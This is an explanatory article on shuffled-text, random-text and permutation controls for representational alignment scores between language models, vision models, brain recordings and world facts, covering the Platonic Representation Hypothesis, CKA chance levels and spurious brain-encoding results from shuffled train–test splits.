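# Shuffled-text and random-text controls in tests of what language models know about the world

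## What alignment studies measure and what a negative control is for

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. To make a prediction, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, with a new set at each layer. Researchers compare these lists with the internal states of models that process images, with recordings of brain activity, and with facts about the world such as the coordinates of cities. When the match is good, they often conclude that the language model has learned something about the world and not just about text.

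A match can also come from the arithmetic of the score, the length of the texts, a few telltale words, or the design of the network before any training. A negative control repeats the measurement with the supposed cause removed. If the match remains, that cause cannot be the whole explanation. Shuffled text and random text are two families of such controls.

### Representations and what researchers compare them with

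A representation is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a model holds internally for an input at a given layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) formally defines it as a function that assigns a feature vector to each input. For a text, the model produces one vector per token (a word or a piece of one), and researchers often average these into a single vector for the whole text.

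The individual numbers have no agreed meaning. Entry 17 in one model has nothing to do with entry 17 in another, and the two models may not even have the same number of entries. Their arrangements of items are comparable, though: which items lie close together and which lie far apart. An alignment score is a number for how similarly two systems arrange the same set of items. (This sense of "alignment" is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.)

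The most direct comparison is between two models on the same items. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with their captions from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and scored how similarly the two kinds of model arranged the items. For each pair of models, they scored the layers of one against the layers of the other and kept the highest value. Language models that were better at predicting text lined up more closely with the vision models. Huh and colleagues hypothesise that networks of different kinds are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In this test, the only link between the two sides is the list of which caption belongs with which image.

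A brain recording can stand in for one of the models. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) point out in *Representational Similarity Analysis* that to test a computational model against brain data, a researcher would have to know which unit of the model corresponds to which channel of the recording, such as a voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan). *Representational geometry*, a 2013 review, explains how to avoid this problem. The researcher builds one table of dissimilarities between items for the model and another for the brain, then correlates the tables, which removes the need to match units to voxels. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016) did this with 118 images, using one 118-by-118 table for each brain region from functional MRI, one for each millisecond from magnetoencephalography, and one for each layer of the network.

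The other side of the comparison can also be a fact, such as a city's latitude. Researchers then usually train a small model, called a probe, to predict the fact from the representation, and report how well it does on cities it was not trained on.

### The scores, worked by hand

Four items are enough to show how the scores work. Suppose a language model and a vision model each represent a cat, a dog, a car and a bus, using a one-number vector for each item. The language model's numbers are 0, 1, 4 and 6, and the vision model's are 0, 2, 5 and 6. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the steps are the same.

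Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, lists how far apart every pair of items is in each system and correlates the two lists. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define it as

RSA(X, Y) = ρ[D(X), D(Y)]

where D(X) and D(Y) are the lists of pairwise dissimilarities and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the entries. Four items make six pairs. The language model's distances are 1 for cat–dog, 2 for car–bus, 3 for dog–car, 4 for cat–car, 5 for dog–bus and 6 for cat–bus. The vision model's distances for those pairs, in the same order, are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 and 6. Four of the six ranks differ by one place, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35) = 0.89.

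Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses inner products instead of distances. Write each system as a matrix with one row per item, and subtract from each column its mean. The linear version is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating a space or stretching it evenly in all directions leaves it unchanged. For vectors of a single number the formula shrinks to the square of the ordinary correlation, which for the four items is (22.25/22.75)² = 0.96.

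CKA uses every pair of items, however unrelated. Huh and colleagues tried it first and saw only a very weak trend. They then switched to a score that ignores distant pairs, reasoning that the exact similarity of an orange to Bill Gates may not be critical. That argument is sensible, but they chose the second score after seeing the results of the first, which is a good reason to want a control.

The score they settled on is mutual nearest neighbours. For each item i, let Aᵢ be its k closest items in one system and Bᵢ its k closest in the other. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

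mutual k-NN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

With k = 1, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours in both systems, and so are the car and the bus. The score is therefore 1, the maximum.

So the same two systems score 0.89, 0.96 or 1 depending on the measure, and all three results are correct. RSA depends on the order of all the distances, CKA also depends on their sizes, and the neighbour score depends only on which items are nearest to each other. A claim that two systems "match" is therefore incomplete without the name of the score used.

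A linear probe works differently, because its target is a single property and not a whole arrangement. It multiplies each entry of the representation h by a weight and adds a constant:

ŷ = w · h + b

The researcher chooses w and b to make the predictions ŷ as close as possible to the true values y on one set of cities, and then tests them on another. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in y that the predictions account for:

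R² = 1 − Σᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the true values. Take Oslo, Prague, Madrid and Cairo as test cities, at roughly 60, 50, 40 and 30 degrees north. If the model's one-number vectors for them are 3.1, 2.7, 1.7 and 0.5, a probe with weight 10 and constant 25 predicts 56, 52, 42 and 30. The squared errors add up to 24 and the squared distances from the mean of 45 add up to 500, so R² = 1 − 24/500 = 0.95. Guessing the mean every time would give 0, and worse guesses give a negative number.

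A probe needs to be tested on held-out cities because it has one weight for each entry of the vector. With thousands of entries and a few hundred training cities, it can usually fit the training latitudes exactly, even if the vectors are noise. Held-out scores also need a baseline, which is why researchers have devised control tasks for probes. A probe can also succeed by finding one faint direction among thousands, so R² for latitude can be high even when the RSA score between the model's arrangement of cities and their arrangement on the globe is low. The same cautions apply when brain researchers use this kind of regression to predict a recording from a model's representations.

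### The logic of a negative control

To test whether a drug kills bacteria, a biologist dissolves it in a solvent and adds the solution to some dishes of bacteria. Other dishes, the negative control, get the solvent alone and are otherwise handled and incubated the same way. If the bacteria in the control dishes die too, the experiment hasn't shown that the drug kills them.

Epidemiologists mostly observe people, so they cannot remove the drug as a laboratory scientist can. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, proposed adapting the laboratory practice to observational studies to detect confounding and bias. Suppose that pensioners vaccinated against influenza die less often in winter than unvaccinated ones. If they also break fewer bones, the two groups must differ in some other way, since the vaccine does not prevent fractures. Perhaps frail people get vaccinated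 less. Guidance by Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), *Negative controls and how to use them*, traces this reasoning to Austin Bradford Hill's criterion of specificity, one of his tests for telling a cause from an association, and credits Lipsitch and colleagues with popularising the term. Political scientists and economists use a similar method, the placebo test, although *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (2025) notes a lack of consensus on what that name covers.

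According to Bots and colleagues, a valid negative control has no causal connection with the thing under study and shares the bias structure of the original comparison, meaning every other way an association could arise. Fractures qualify only if frailty affects both fractures and winter deaths.

Researchers who study language models have an advantage over epidemiologists because they can rerun the whole measurement with any part altered. A control must still remove the supposed cause and leave everything else in place, and almost every dispute over a particular control is about a failure to do one or the other. If the words of a sentence about Paris are shuffled, it still contains "Paris" and "France", so the score may survive because much of the meaning is still there. Random tokens remove the meaning, but they are also unlike anything in the training data. The score may then collapse because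 the network is in an abnormal state, whatever the role of meaning.

Epidemiologists have had longer to learn how negative controls can mislead. The methods article *Negative Controls: Concepts and Caveats* warns that they can lack both sensitivity and specificity. Two opposing biases can cancel and give a null result, and a non-null result can come from a bias that the main comparison does not share. A partial remedy is a positive control, a rerun in which the effect should survive. For text, this might be a paraphrase. If the score falls as far for a paraphrase as for a scramble, the test is sensitive to wording and provides little evidence about meaning. Bots and colleagues also advise researchers to decide in advance what they will count as a null result. That advice is easy to ignore when a score drops by half and both sides of an argument can cite part of the result as support.

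One shuffled rerun is rarely enough, because it can score high by chance. In the four-item example, suppose the language model's cat is paired with the vision model's car, the dog with the bus, the car with the cat and the bus with the dog. Every pairing is now wrong, yet the neighbour score is still 1, because both systems still have two close pairs in the same positions on the list. This happens easily with four items but is extremely unlikely with a thousand. Researchers therefore repeat the shuffle many times and compare the observed score with the resulting null distribution, which is the spread of scores that arises when no real relation exists. Similarly, in epidemiology, Bots and colleagues describe a method by Martijn Schuemie and colleagues that estimates the spread of systematic error from many negative controls at once. Its two original applications used 37 and 67 controls.

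Controls of this kind have already changed minds in neural network research. Saliency methods produce heatmaps meant to show which parts of an image drove a network's decision. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe how Adebayo and colleagues tested a set of these methods in 2018. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, and separately trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Many of the methods still gave nearly identical heatmaps. Many of the heatmaps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained network. People's eyes are drawn to edges, so the heatmaps looked convincing whether or not they had anything to do with the model.

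### Four claims that one score can seem to support

A high alignment score or R² can seem to support any of four claims, and papers slide between them easily.

The weakest claim is that the score is above chance. Gröger and colleagues define the null hypothesis as no relationship between the two sets of vectors beyond what each set's own statistics produce. The control is a pairing shuffle, which randomly reassigns the captions among the images, or the latitudes among the cities. The expected score after shuffling is often not zero, and each score has its own chance level.

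A stronger claim is that the score depends on meaning and not on surface features of the text. If cluttered images tend to get long captions, a language model whose vectors mostly reflect caption length would align with a vision model whose vectors mostly reflect clutter. This result would pass a pairing shuffle because the relation between length and clutter is real. To rule this out, a researcher has to scramble the words, substitute random text of the same length, or find the floor, which is the score that simple features such as length and word counts reach without a model.

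A score can depend on the content of the text without depending on training. A network with random weights still assigns each word its own arbitrary but fixed vector. Two captions that both contain "horse" therefore get somewhat similar average vectors, and their images both show horses, so some alignment can appear before the network has learned anything. The controls for this are a random-weight model with the same architecture and a model trained on shuffled text.

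The strongest claim is that the model represents the world and not only the statistics of words. This is hard to establish because of the distributional hypothesis, which Millière (2024) describes in *Language Models as Models of Language*. Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. Word2Vec, a method from 2013, learns one fixed vector per word from such contexts, and its vectors capture analogies as arithmetic. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector closest to "queen". These static embeddings ignore word order and cannot separate two senses of one word. If they match the vision model, the brain or the map as well as a full language model does, word co-occurrence is enough to explain the match.

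Researchers disagree about whether that would count against the claim about the world. People mention neighbouring cities together because the cities are neighbours, so word statistics already contain some geographic information. Huh and colleagues treat images and text as projections of one underlying reality, and on that view a good enough model of the statistics becomes a model of what produced them. A sceptic can reply that a probe may recover latitude from vectors that the model never uses as a map. Testing that requires changing the part of the representation that supposedly encodes latitude and checking whether the model's answers about places change with it, because rerunning the study with scrambled input can't settle the question.

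The table sets out the main controls, with the paraphrase as the one positive control among them.

| Control | What it destroys | What it keeps | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing shuffle | Which item in one set belongs with which in the other | Both sets of vectors, their size and internal arrangement | Above chance |
| Word-order shuffle | Grammar, and who did what to whom | The words themselves, their number and frequency | Meaning |
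| Random tokens | All content and all resemblance to ordinary language | Text length, if matched | Meaning |
| Words drawn by frequency | Content and order | Length, if matched, and typical word frequencies | Meaning |
| Unrelated passage | The relation between text and item | Fluent language, and length if matched | Meaning |
| Surface-feature baseline (the floor) | The language model as a whole | Length, word counts and similar features of the text | Meaning |
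| Random-weight model | Everything learned in training | Architecture, input text, identity of the words | Training |
| Model trained on shuffled text | Word order as a source of learning | Architecture, training procedure, word frequencies | Training |
| Static embedding | Processing of context and order | Which words tend to occur together | World, not only word statistics |
| Paraphrase (positive control) | The exact wording | The meaning | Meaning: the score should survive |

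## Shuffling the pairing: how high an alignment score is by chance

A pairing shuffle tests the weakest of the four claims, that two systems match better than unrelated ones would. For some scores this test matters even with a thousand items, because unrelated systems can reach 0.5 or more, depending on the size of the networks. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a good test case, since its main evidence is that alignment rises as models get better, and better models are usually bigger.

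### The hypothesis and the scores behind it

Huh and colleagues hypothesise that neural networks converge on one model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and captions correspond to the shadows.

Part of their case is a mathematical argument about an idealised world. This world is a sequence of discrete events, and each kind of observation (an image, a word) corresponds one-to-one with the events. A learner gets pairs of observations and has to tell the pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. Its best solution is to give each observation a vector such that, for any two observations a and b,

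⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

The left side is the inner product of the two vectors, P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Relabelling events one-to-one doesn't change how often they occur together, so a learner trained only on images and one trained only on words end up with the same table of inner products. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations, and real captions leave out most of what is in an image.

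The evidence comes from the 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images described earlier, scored by mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10. The language models came from three families: BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The vision models included some trained to classify images, some trained on images without labels, and CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. Huh and colleagues measured each language model's ability by how well it predicted 4 million tokens of web text, and alignment rose roughly linearly with that ability. CLIP aligned best, as expected, since it had also learned from text.

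The scores were low. The highest was about 0.16 out of 1, which means that an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment blurred by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. Progress on that question requires knowing what unrelated systems would score.

### What a shuffled pairing looks like

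Here are four captions from the Wikipedia set, with one possible shuffle. The captions are among the examples in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026).

| Image | Its own caption | Caption after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| A lighthouse | Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog | Ondina vitrea (Brusina, 1866) |
| A car | 2004 Volvo S80 S Automatic 2.4 Rear | Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog |
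| A sea snail's shell | Ondina vitrea (Brusina, 1866) | Map of the urban area of Novi Sad |
| A city map | Map of the urban area of Novi Sad | 2004 Volvo S80 S Automatic 2.4 Rear |

Shuffling the pairing changes only the list that links captions to images, so neither model has to be run again. Each caption and the language model's vector for it stay the same. The vectors for the two lighthouse captions in the full set, for example, are as close to each other as before.

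In a brain study, the researcher shuffles which sentence is paired with which brain recording. Suppose a volunteer reads four sentences in a scanner, and the researcher has one recording and one language-model vector for each. The true pairing links recording 1 to sentence 1, and so on. A shuffle might link recordings 1, 2, 3 and 4 to sentences 3, 1, 4 and 2. The words inside each sentence stay in order, so this control differs from scrambling the text, although both are often called "shuffled".

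### From shuffled scores to a calibrated score

Gröger and colleagues turn the shuffle into a correction that works for any alignment score. For a single pair of representations, the procedure is this:

1. Compute the score for the true pairing, s_obs.
2. Put the rows of one system in random order, leave the other system alone, and compute the score again. Do this K times, with a new random order each time.
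3. Sort all K + 1 scores from lowest to highest, including the true one. The critical value τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the rate of false alarms the researcher will tolerate.
4. Compute a p-value and a calibrated score.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores ≥ s_obs) / (K + 1)

and the calibrated score is

s_cal = max[(s_obs − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0]

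where s_max is the highest value the score can take, usually 1. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, τ is the 191st of 201 scores. If no shuffled score reaches the true one, p is 1/201, or about 0.005. The extra 1 in the formula stands for the true pairing, which is itself one of the possible orders, so p can never be zero.

The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the systems were unrelated. The calibrated score measures how far the true score rises above the critical value, as a fraction of the distance from the critical value to a perfect score. It is 0 for any score that doesn't exceed the critical value, and a perfect match still scores 1.

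If the two systems are unrelated, the true pairing is just another random order, and its score is equally likely to land anywhere in the sorted list, so it will exceed τ at most 5% of the time. This assumes that the items are interchangeable, which is false for samples that come in clusters or sequences. In simulations with independent noise, Gröger and colleagues found that the false-alarm rate stayed at or below 5%.

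They recommend at least 200 shuffles, which run fast enough that computing time is not a good reason to leave this control out. On a single older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for mutual nearest neighbours.

### Why unrelated systems don't score zero

Mutual nearest neighbours has the simplest chance level. With 1,024 items, each item has 1,023 possible neighbours. If the two systems are unrelated, any one of its ten neighbours in the first system has a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being among its ten in the second. The expected score is therefore

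k/(n − 1) = 10/1,023 ≈ 0.0098

or roughly one shared neighbour for every ten items. The width of the representation, meaning the number of entries d in each vector, doesn't appear in the formula. By this standard the highest raw score that Huh and colleagues found, 0.16, is about 16 times the chance level.

CKA behaves very differently. Its numerator, ‖XᵀY‖², is a sum of squares, and squares cannot cancel each other out. Suppose X and Y are independent noise, with every column scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of XᵀY then averages zero, but its square averages n − 1. There is one such entry for every combination of a column in X and a column in Y, so wider representations add more positive terms. Gröger and colleagues give the result for the matrix C = XᵀY/(n − 1):

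E‖C‖² = d_x d_y / (n − 1)

CKA divides by terms that also grow with width, but more slowly, so its chance level grows in proportion to d/n when the width d is much smaller than the number of items n. For two matrices of Gaussian noise with equal width, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.11 for a width of 128, 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192.

CKA can be high by chance because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so each item is similar to itself and to practically nothing else. Whatever the items are, both systems' tables of inner products have large values along the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which raises the CKA score. RSA leaves out the comparison of each item with itself and correlates the remaining distances. Its chance level stayed near zero in the simulations.

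Unlike pure noise, real representations have correlated entries, so they behave like narrower representations and d/(n + d) overstates their chance level. This is a good reason to measure the level by shuffling the actual vectors instead of relying on a formula.

Width also inflates CKA when a real relation exists. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the true CKA between two noisy systems is, say, 0.25, the value computed from a fixed number of items drifts towards 1 as the systems get wider. A researcher comparing a narrow model with a wide one could therefore report an increase in alignment that is entirely due to width.

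Depth adds a second problem, because Huh and colleagues, like many researchers, report only the best-matching pair of layers. The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If M is the number of layer pairs, μ the average chance score and σ a measure of its spread, then

E[highest score] ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M)

for some constant C. Two models with 2 layers each have 4 layer pairs, while two with 128 layers each have 16,384, which makes the last term about 2.6 times as large. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller, but it is still an increase.

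Gröger and colleagues show with simulated networks that correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't solve this. The shuffle test has to repeat the whole procedure, including taking the maximum. For each random order, the researcher applies the same order to every layer of one model, recomputes the scores for all the layer pairs and keeps the highest. The highest score from the true pairing is then compared with the highest scores from the shuffled pairings.

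For mutual nearest neighbours the correction is small. If the items were independent, the chance score for 1,024 of them would have a standard deviation of only about 0.001, so even the best of several hundred layer pairs should rarely pass 0.014. Taking that as the critical value, the raw score of 0.16 becomes

(0.16 − 0.014) / (1 − 0.014) ≈ 0.15

For a made-up CKA score of 0.60 with a critical value of 0.50, the same calculation gives 0.10/0.50 = 0.20, a third of the original score.

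### The trend after calibration

More capable language models tend to be wider and deeper, which raises their chance level for CKA. A graph of raw CKA against capability would therefore slope upwards even if no two models had anything in common.

Gröger and colleagues tested how much of the published trend this explains by repeating the Platonic experiment with the same kinds of model and 1,024 image–text pairs. They used 204 combinations of a language model and a vision model, with widths from about a fifth of the number of image–text pairs to eight times that number. They correlated each alignment score with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

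| Alignment score | Correlation with capability before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with self-comparisons removed | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (how well one space can be rotated onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 combinations passed the significance test, most with the lowest p-value possible with 500 shuffles. So the weakest claim holds for every pair of models, whether alignment is measured by CKA or by neighbours. The claim that agreement is growing, however, depends on which score is used.

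This considerably weakens the version of the hypothesis in which whole spaces come to have the same geometry. The correlation of 0.45 is not zero, but it rests on much less evidence than the number 204 suggests, because the 204 combinations involve only 12 language models. The evidence that Huh and colleagues themselves relied on is only slightly weakened, because it came from the neighbour score.

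I would not read too much into the survival of the neighbour score, though, if "survival" suggests a narrow escape.

The alignment score's chance level is nearly the same for every pair of models, so calibration subtracts about the same amount from each score and can hardly change a correlation. The result shows that width and depth did not produce the trend, but it does not test other possible causes.

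Gröger and colleagues use these results to propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. Increasingly, the same items are close to each other in different models. A version of CKA that depends mostly on short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models still differ in how close those items are. The same contrast between CKA and neighbours appeared when video models replaced the image models.

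### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. Either difference could explain the contrast between the two scores.

To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global score that leaves out distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that the two systems' trees have in common:

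S = |T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1)

In the earlier four-item example, both trees consist of the links cat–dog, dog–car and car–bus, so S = 1. After a pairing shuffle, the expected score is 2/n, or about 0.002 for 1,024 items.

They then made both scores gradually stricter about distance. Each shared link gets a weight between 0 and 1, which is

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

where D_X and D_Y are the lengths of the link in the two systems, each rescaled to a common standard. Here τ sets the strictness and has nothing to do with the critical value above. At τ = 1 the weight is simply the shorter length divided by the longer. The cat and the dog are 1 apart in the language model and 2 apart in the vision model, which gives a weight of 0.5. Car–bus also gets 0.5, and dog–car, at 3 in both, gets 1. The tree score falls from 1 to 0.67. At τ = 0.01 the two mismatched links count for almost nothing,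 and the score is 0.33.

Using the same calibration, You and colleagues found that agreement about links generally grows with model capacity at both local and global scales. As they required closer agreement about distances, the scores fell and the trend flattened at both scales. Local and global scores differed mainly under the strictest setting. They argue that the important distinction is between links and distances, and that the Aristotelian hypothesis wrongly limits convergence to local neighbourhoods.

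The calibrated tree score is good evidence that the trend does not depend on one particular neighbour count, but weaker evidence that the systems agree about how distant groups of items fit together. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its single nearest neighbour. Since every item has such a link and at most two items can share one, these links make up more than half of the tree. Two systems that agreed only about nearest neighbours would therefore score well on this "global" measure.

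### From a thousand items to fifteen million

All of these tests used about a thousand items, and Koepke and colleagues argue that this is too few. In a small set, an item's nearest neighbour may be barely related to it. Among 1,024 captions, the closest ones to "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog" included a Welsh beach, a Swiss mountain and a stretch of Vienna's ring road. Among a million captions, they included a beach on the same island and lighthouses elsewhere. Two models can agree on neighbours in the small set because it contains no better matches.

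Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries, removed near-duplicates and enlarged the set searched for neighbours. As the set grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. With a million items, every model scored close to zero, and the upward trend with language ability largely vanished.

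Both scores are too high to be explained by chance, but a score can be far above chance even when very few neighbours match. The score of 0.135 is about 14 times the chance level for 1,024 items, and 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million, so a pairing shuffle would make the result for the larger set look more impressive. Yet a score of 0.008 means that fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matches, and most of the few matches that Koepke and colleagues found at the largest scales were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

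Koepke and colleagues tested whether any two models would diverge in so large a set by comparing models of the same kind on up to a million items. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on an item's nearest neighbour 59% to 62% of the time, and two sizes of DINOv2 did so 35% to 45% of the time. Agreement did not collapse as the set grew. This is a useful positive control, but it makes agreement easier because the paired models come from the same family and receive identical inputs, whereas a caption omits most of what its image shows.

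Another experiment used ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with detailed captions averaging 981 words. As the number of images per class rose to 49, each model more often picked a neighbour from the right class, reaching 46% for DINOv2 and 58% for OpenLLaMA. The two models picked the same image only about 11% of the time. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share coarse categories but organise the details differently.

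That conclusion is a little too strong for these figures. If the two models always picked images from the same class, but at random within it, they would pick the same image 1 time in 49, or 2%. Eleven per cent is well above that, so with very detailed captions there is also some agreement within classes. The evidence that agreement is mostly coarse is stronger for ordinary captions. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at one hundredth of the size of the set, the score stayed relatively stable as the set grew.

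They also tested the original prediction across 55 language models, and the recent ones did not follow the line fitted to the older ones, even with the original 1,024 items. The average R² of the extrapolated lines was between −8.6 and −3.7, far worse than predicting the mean every time. The neighbour trend that survived calibration may therefore be specific to one generation of models as well as to a small set of items.

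Agreement dropped when Koepke and colleagues added several captions for each image, or several images for each caption. An image's nearest neighbour may then be another picture of the same scene, while its caption's nearest neighbour describes a different scene. They leave open whether the models are less aligned in this setting or the score no longer measures alignment properly.

### A shared topic passes the test

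Shuffling the pairing removes every relation between the paired items, including the uninteresting ones. Anything an image has in common with its own caption will raise the true score but not the shuffled ones.

Suppose the 1,024 items fall into 16 equal topics, such as cars, maps and sea snails. Suppose also that both models place items of the same topic close together but arrange them at random within the topic. Each item has 63 others in its topic, and its ten neighbours in each model are a random ten of those. The expected score is 10/63, or 0.16, which is the highest score Huh and colleagues reported. A shuffle would lower it to 0.0098, and the p-value would be as low as the number of shuffles allows.

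The example shows that topic alone could produce a score of this size, but it doesn't prove that the real models represent only 16 topics. It also matches part of what happens in larger sets. If k is one hundredth of the items, the expected score stays at 0.16 for any number of items, and if k stays at 10, the score falls towards zero. The measured 0.008 at 15 million is higher than topic alone would give, although the remaining near-duplicates could account for some of the difference.

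A language model may not need to understand the captions to sort them by topic. In the Wikipedia set, captions of sea snails tend to have a Latin name followed by a surname and a year, while captions of cars have a year, a make and an engine size. A model that detected only these formats would group snails with snails and cars with cars, and a vision model would form the same groups from the pictures. Caption length could have the same effect, as in the earlier example of cluttered images.

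Length also complicates a result that Huh and colleagues use to support their hypothesis. They had a language model summarise very detailed captions to different degrees, and found that alignment was higher for the more detailed versions. They explain this by saying that richer captions carry more of the information in the image. That is plausible, but the richer captions were also longer, and shuffling the pairing cannot separate the effect of information from the effect of length. Scrambled captions or unrelated text of the same length would be more informative controls.

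*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this weakness to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If an internal state occurs when horses are present and also when cows are present on dark nights, correlation alone cannot settle whether it represents horses or "horses or cows in the dark". The paper argues that the methods used to support the Platonic hypothesis rest on covariance, so they cannot resolve this problem, and using them risks mistaking spurious correlation for representation. Permutation calibration deals well with spurious correlations that arise by chance, but it does not help when a correlation is real and involves the wrong property.

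A researcher who suspects that a particular property explains the alignment can shuffle captions only among items that share that property. In the example with 16 topics, shuffling captions only within each topic would produce scores of about 0.16, the same as the true score, so the apparent alignment would vanish. This works only for properties that someone has thought of and recorded.

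## Shuffling when the samples depend on each other

Shuffling the pairing freely is valid only if the items could have come in any order. Captions sampled from Wikipedia roughly meet that condition, but successive seconds of a brain recording do not. Several studies comparing language models with brains ignored the dependence between successive samples, and some of their best-known conclusions have not held up.

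### Exchangeability

The condition is called exchangeability. Gröger and colleagues write it as

P(X, Y) = P(X, π(Y)) for every permutation π

where X and Y are the two sets of vectors, π(Y) is Y with its rows in a new order, and the probabilities are those that hold when X and Y are unrelated. In words, if there is no real relation, the observed pairing is as likely as any other.

A slow drift breaks this condition. Suppose that a brain scanner's signal drifts steadily over six scans, either from 1 up to 6 or from 6 down to 1, and that one entry of a language model's vector also drifts steadily up or down as the text goes on, for unrelated reasons. The two directions agree half the time, and the correlation is then 1. Only one of the 720 possible orders of the scans gives a correlation of 1, so shuffling them gives a p-value of 1/720, or 0.0014. The true probability of such a match is 1/2.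 Shuffling underestimates it because 718 of the 720 orders are ones that a steadily drifting signal never produces.

Clusters have the same effect. Suppose 12 sentences come from four passages of three sentences each, and each system gives the same number to every sentence in a passage. Two unrelated systems will rank the four passages the same way 1 time in 24. If a researcher shuffles the 12 sentences freely, the rankings will match only 1 time in 369,600.

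### Shuffled train–test splits

In a typical brain study, researchers fit a linear regression that predicts the brain recording from a language model's representations of the same text. They then test it on held-out data, as with the latitude probe.

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this with 43 models and three datasets in *The neural architecture of language* (2021). GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, gave the best predictions. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that the brain processes language by prediction.

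| Dataset | Recording | Material | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | Functional MRI, 10 people | 168 passages of 3 or 4 sentences | 627 sentences |
| Fedorenko2016 | Electrodes on the brain, 5 people | 52 sentences of 8 words | 416 words |
| Blank2014 | Functional MRI, 5 people | 8 stories | 1,317 scans, one every 2 seconds |

They used a shuffled split, which divides the samples between training and test sets without regard to time. This is a flaw in the measurement, not a negative control. Unlike a pairing shuffle, it leaves every sentence with its own recording and only changes which samples the regression trains on. It tends to raise the score because the first and third sentences of a passage can be in the training set while the second is in the test set. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so the response to the second sentence resembles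 the responses to the other two.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a model that could use only this resemblance. They represented each sample as a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, then blurred these vectors within each passage so that neighbouring sentences overlapped. With two passages of three sentences each, the second sentence might become (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0) and the fourth (0, 0, 0, 0.7, 0.3, 0). Because the vectors contain no information about the words, a sound test of language processing should give the model a score of zero. The model, called OASM ("orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model"), therefore serves as the negative control.

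With shuffled splits, OASM beat GPT2-XL in both of the experiments that make up Pereira2018. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the comparison and found that OASM did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. To measure how far the two models explain the same variance, they fitted a regression with both and computed

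Ω = 1 − (R²_both − R²_OASM) / R²_GPT2-XL

If GPT2-XL alone explains 10% of the variance, OASM 12% and the two together 14%, then GPT2-XL adds only 2 of its 10 percentage points to OASM, so Ω is 80%. Measured Ω was over 80% for Pereira2018, over 50% for Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100% for Blank2014. The effect is probably weaker in Fedorenko2016 because electrode signals change faster than the blood-flow signal in functional MRI. On Blank2014, Feghhi and colleagues report that the R² of OASM was 103.6 times that of GPT2-XL, but the ratio is this large mostly because the R² of GPT2-XL was close to zero.

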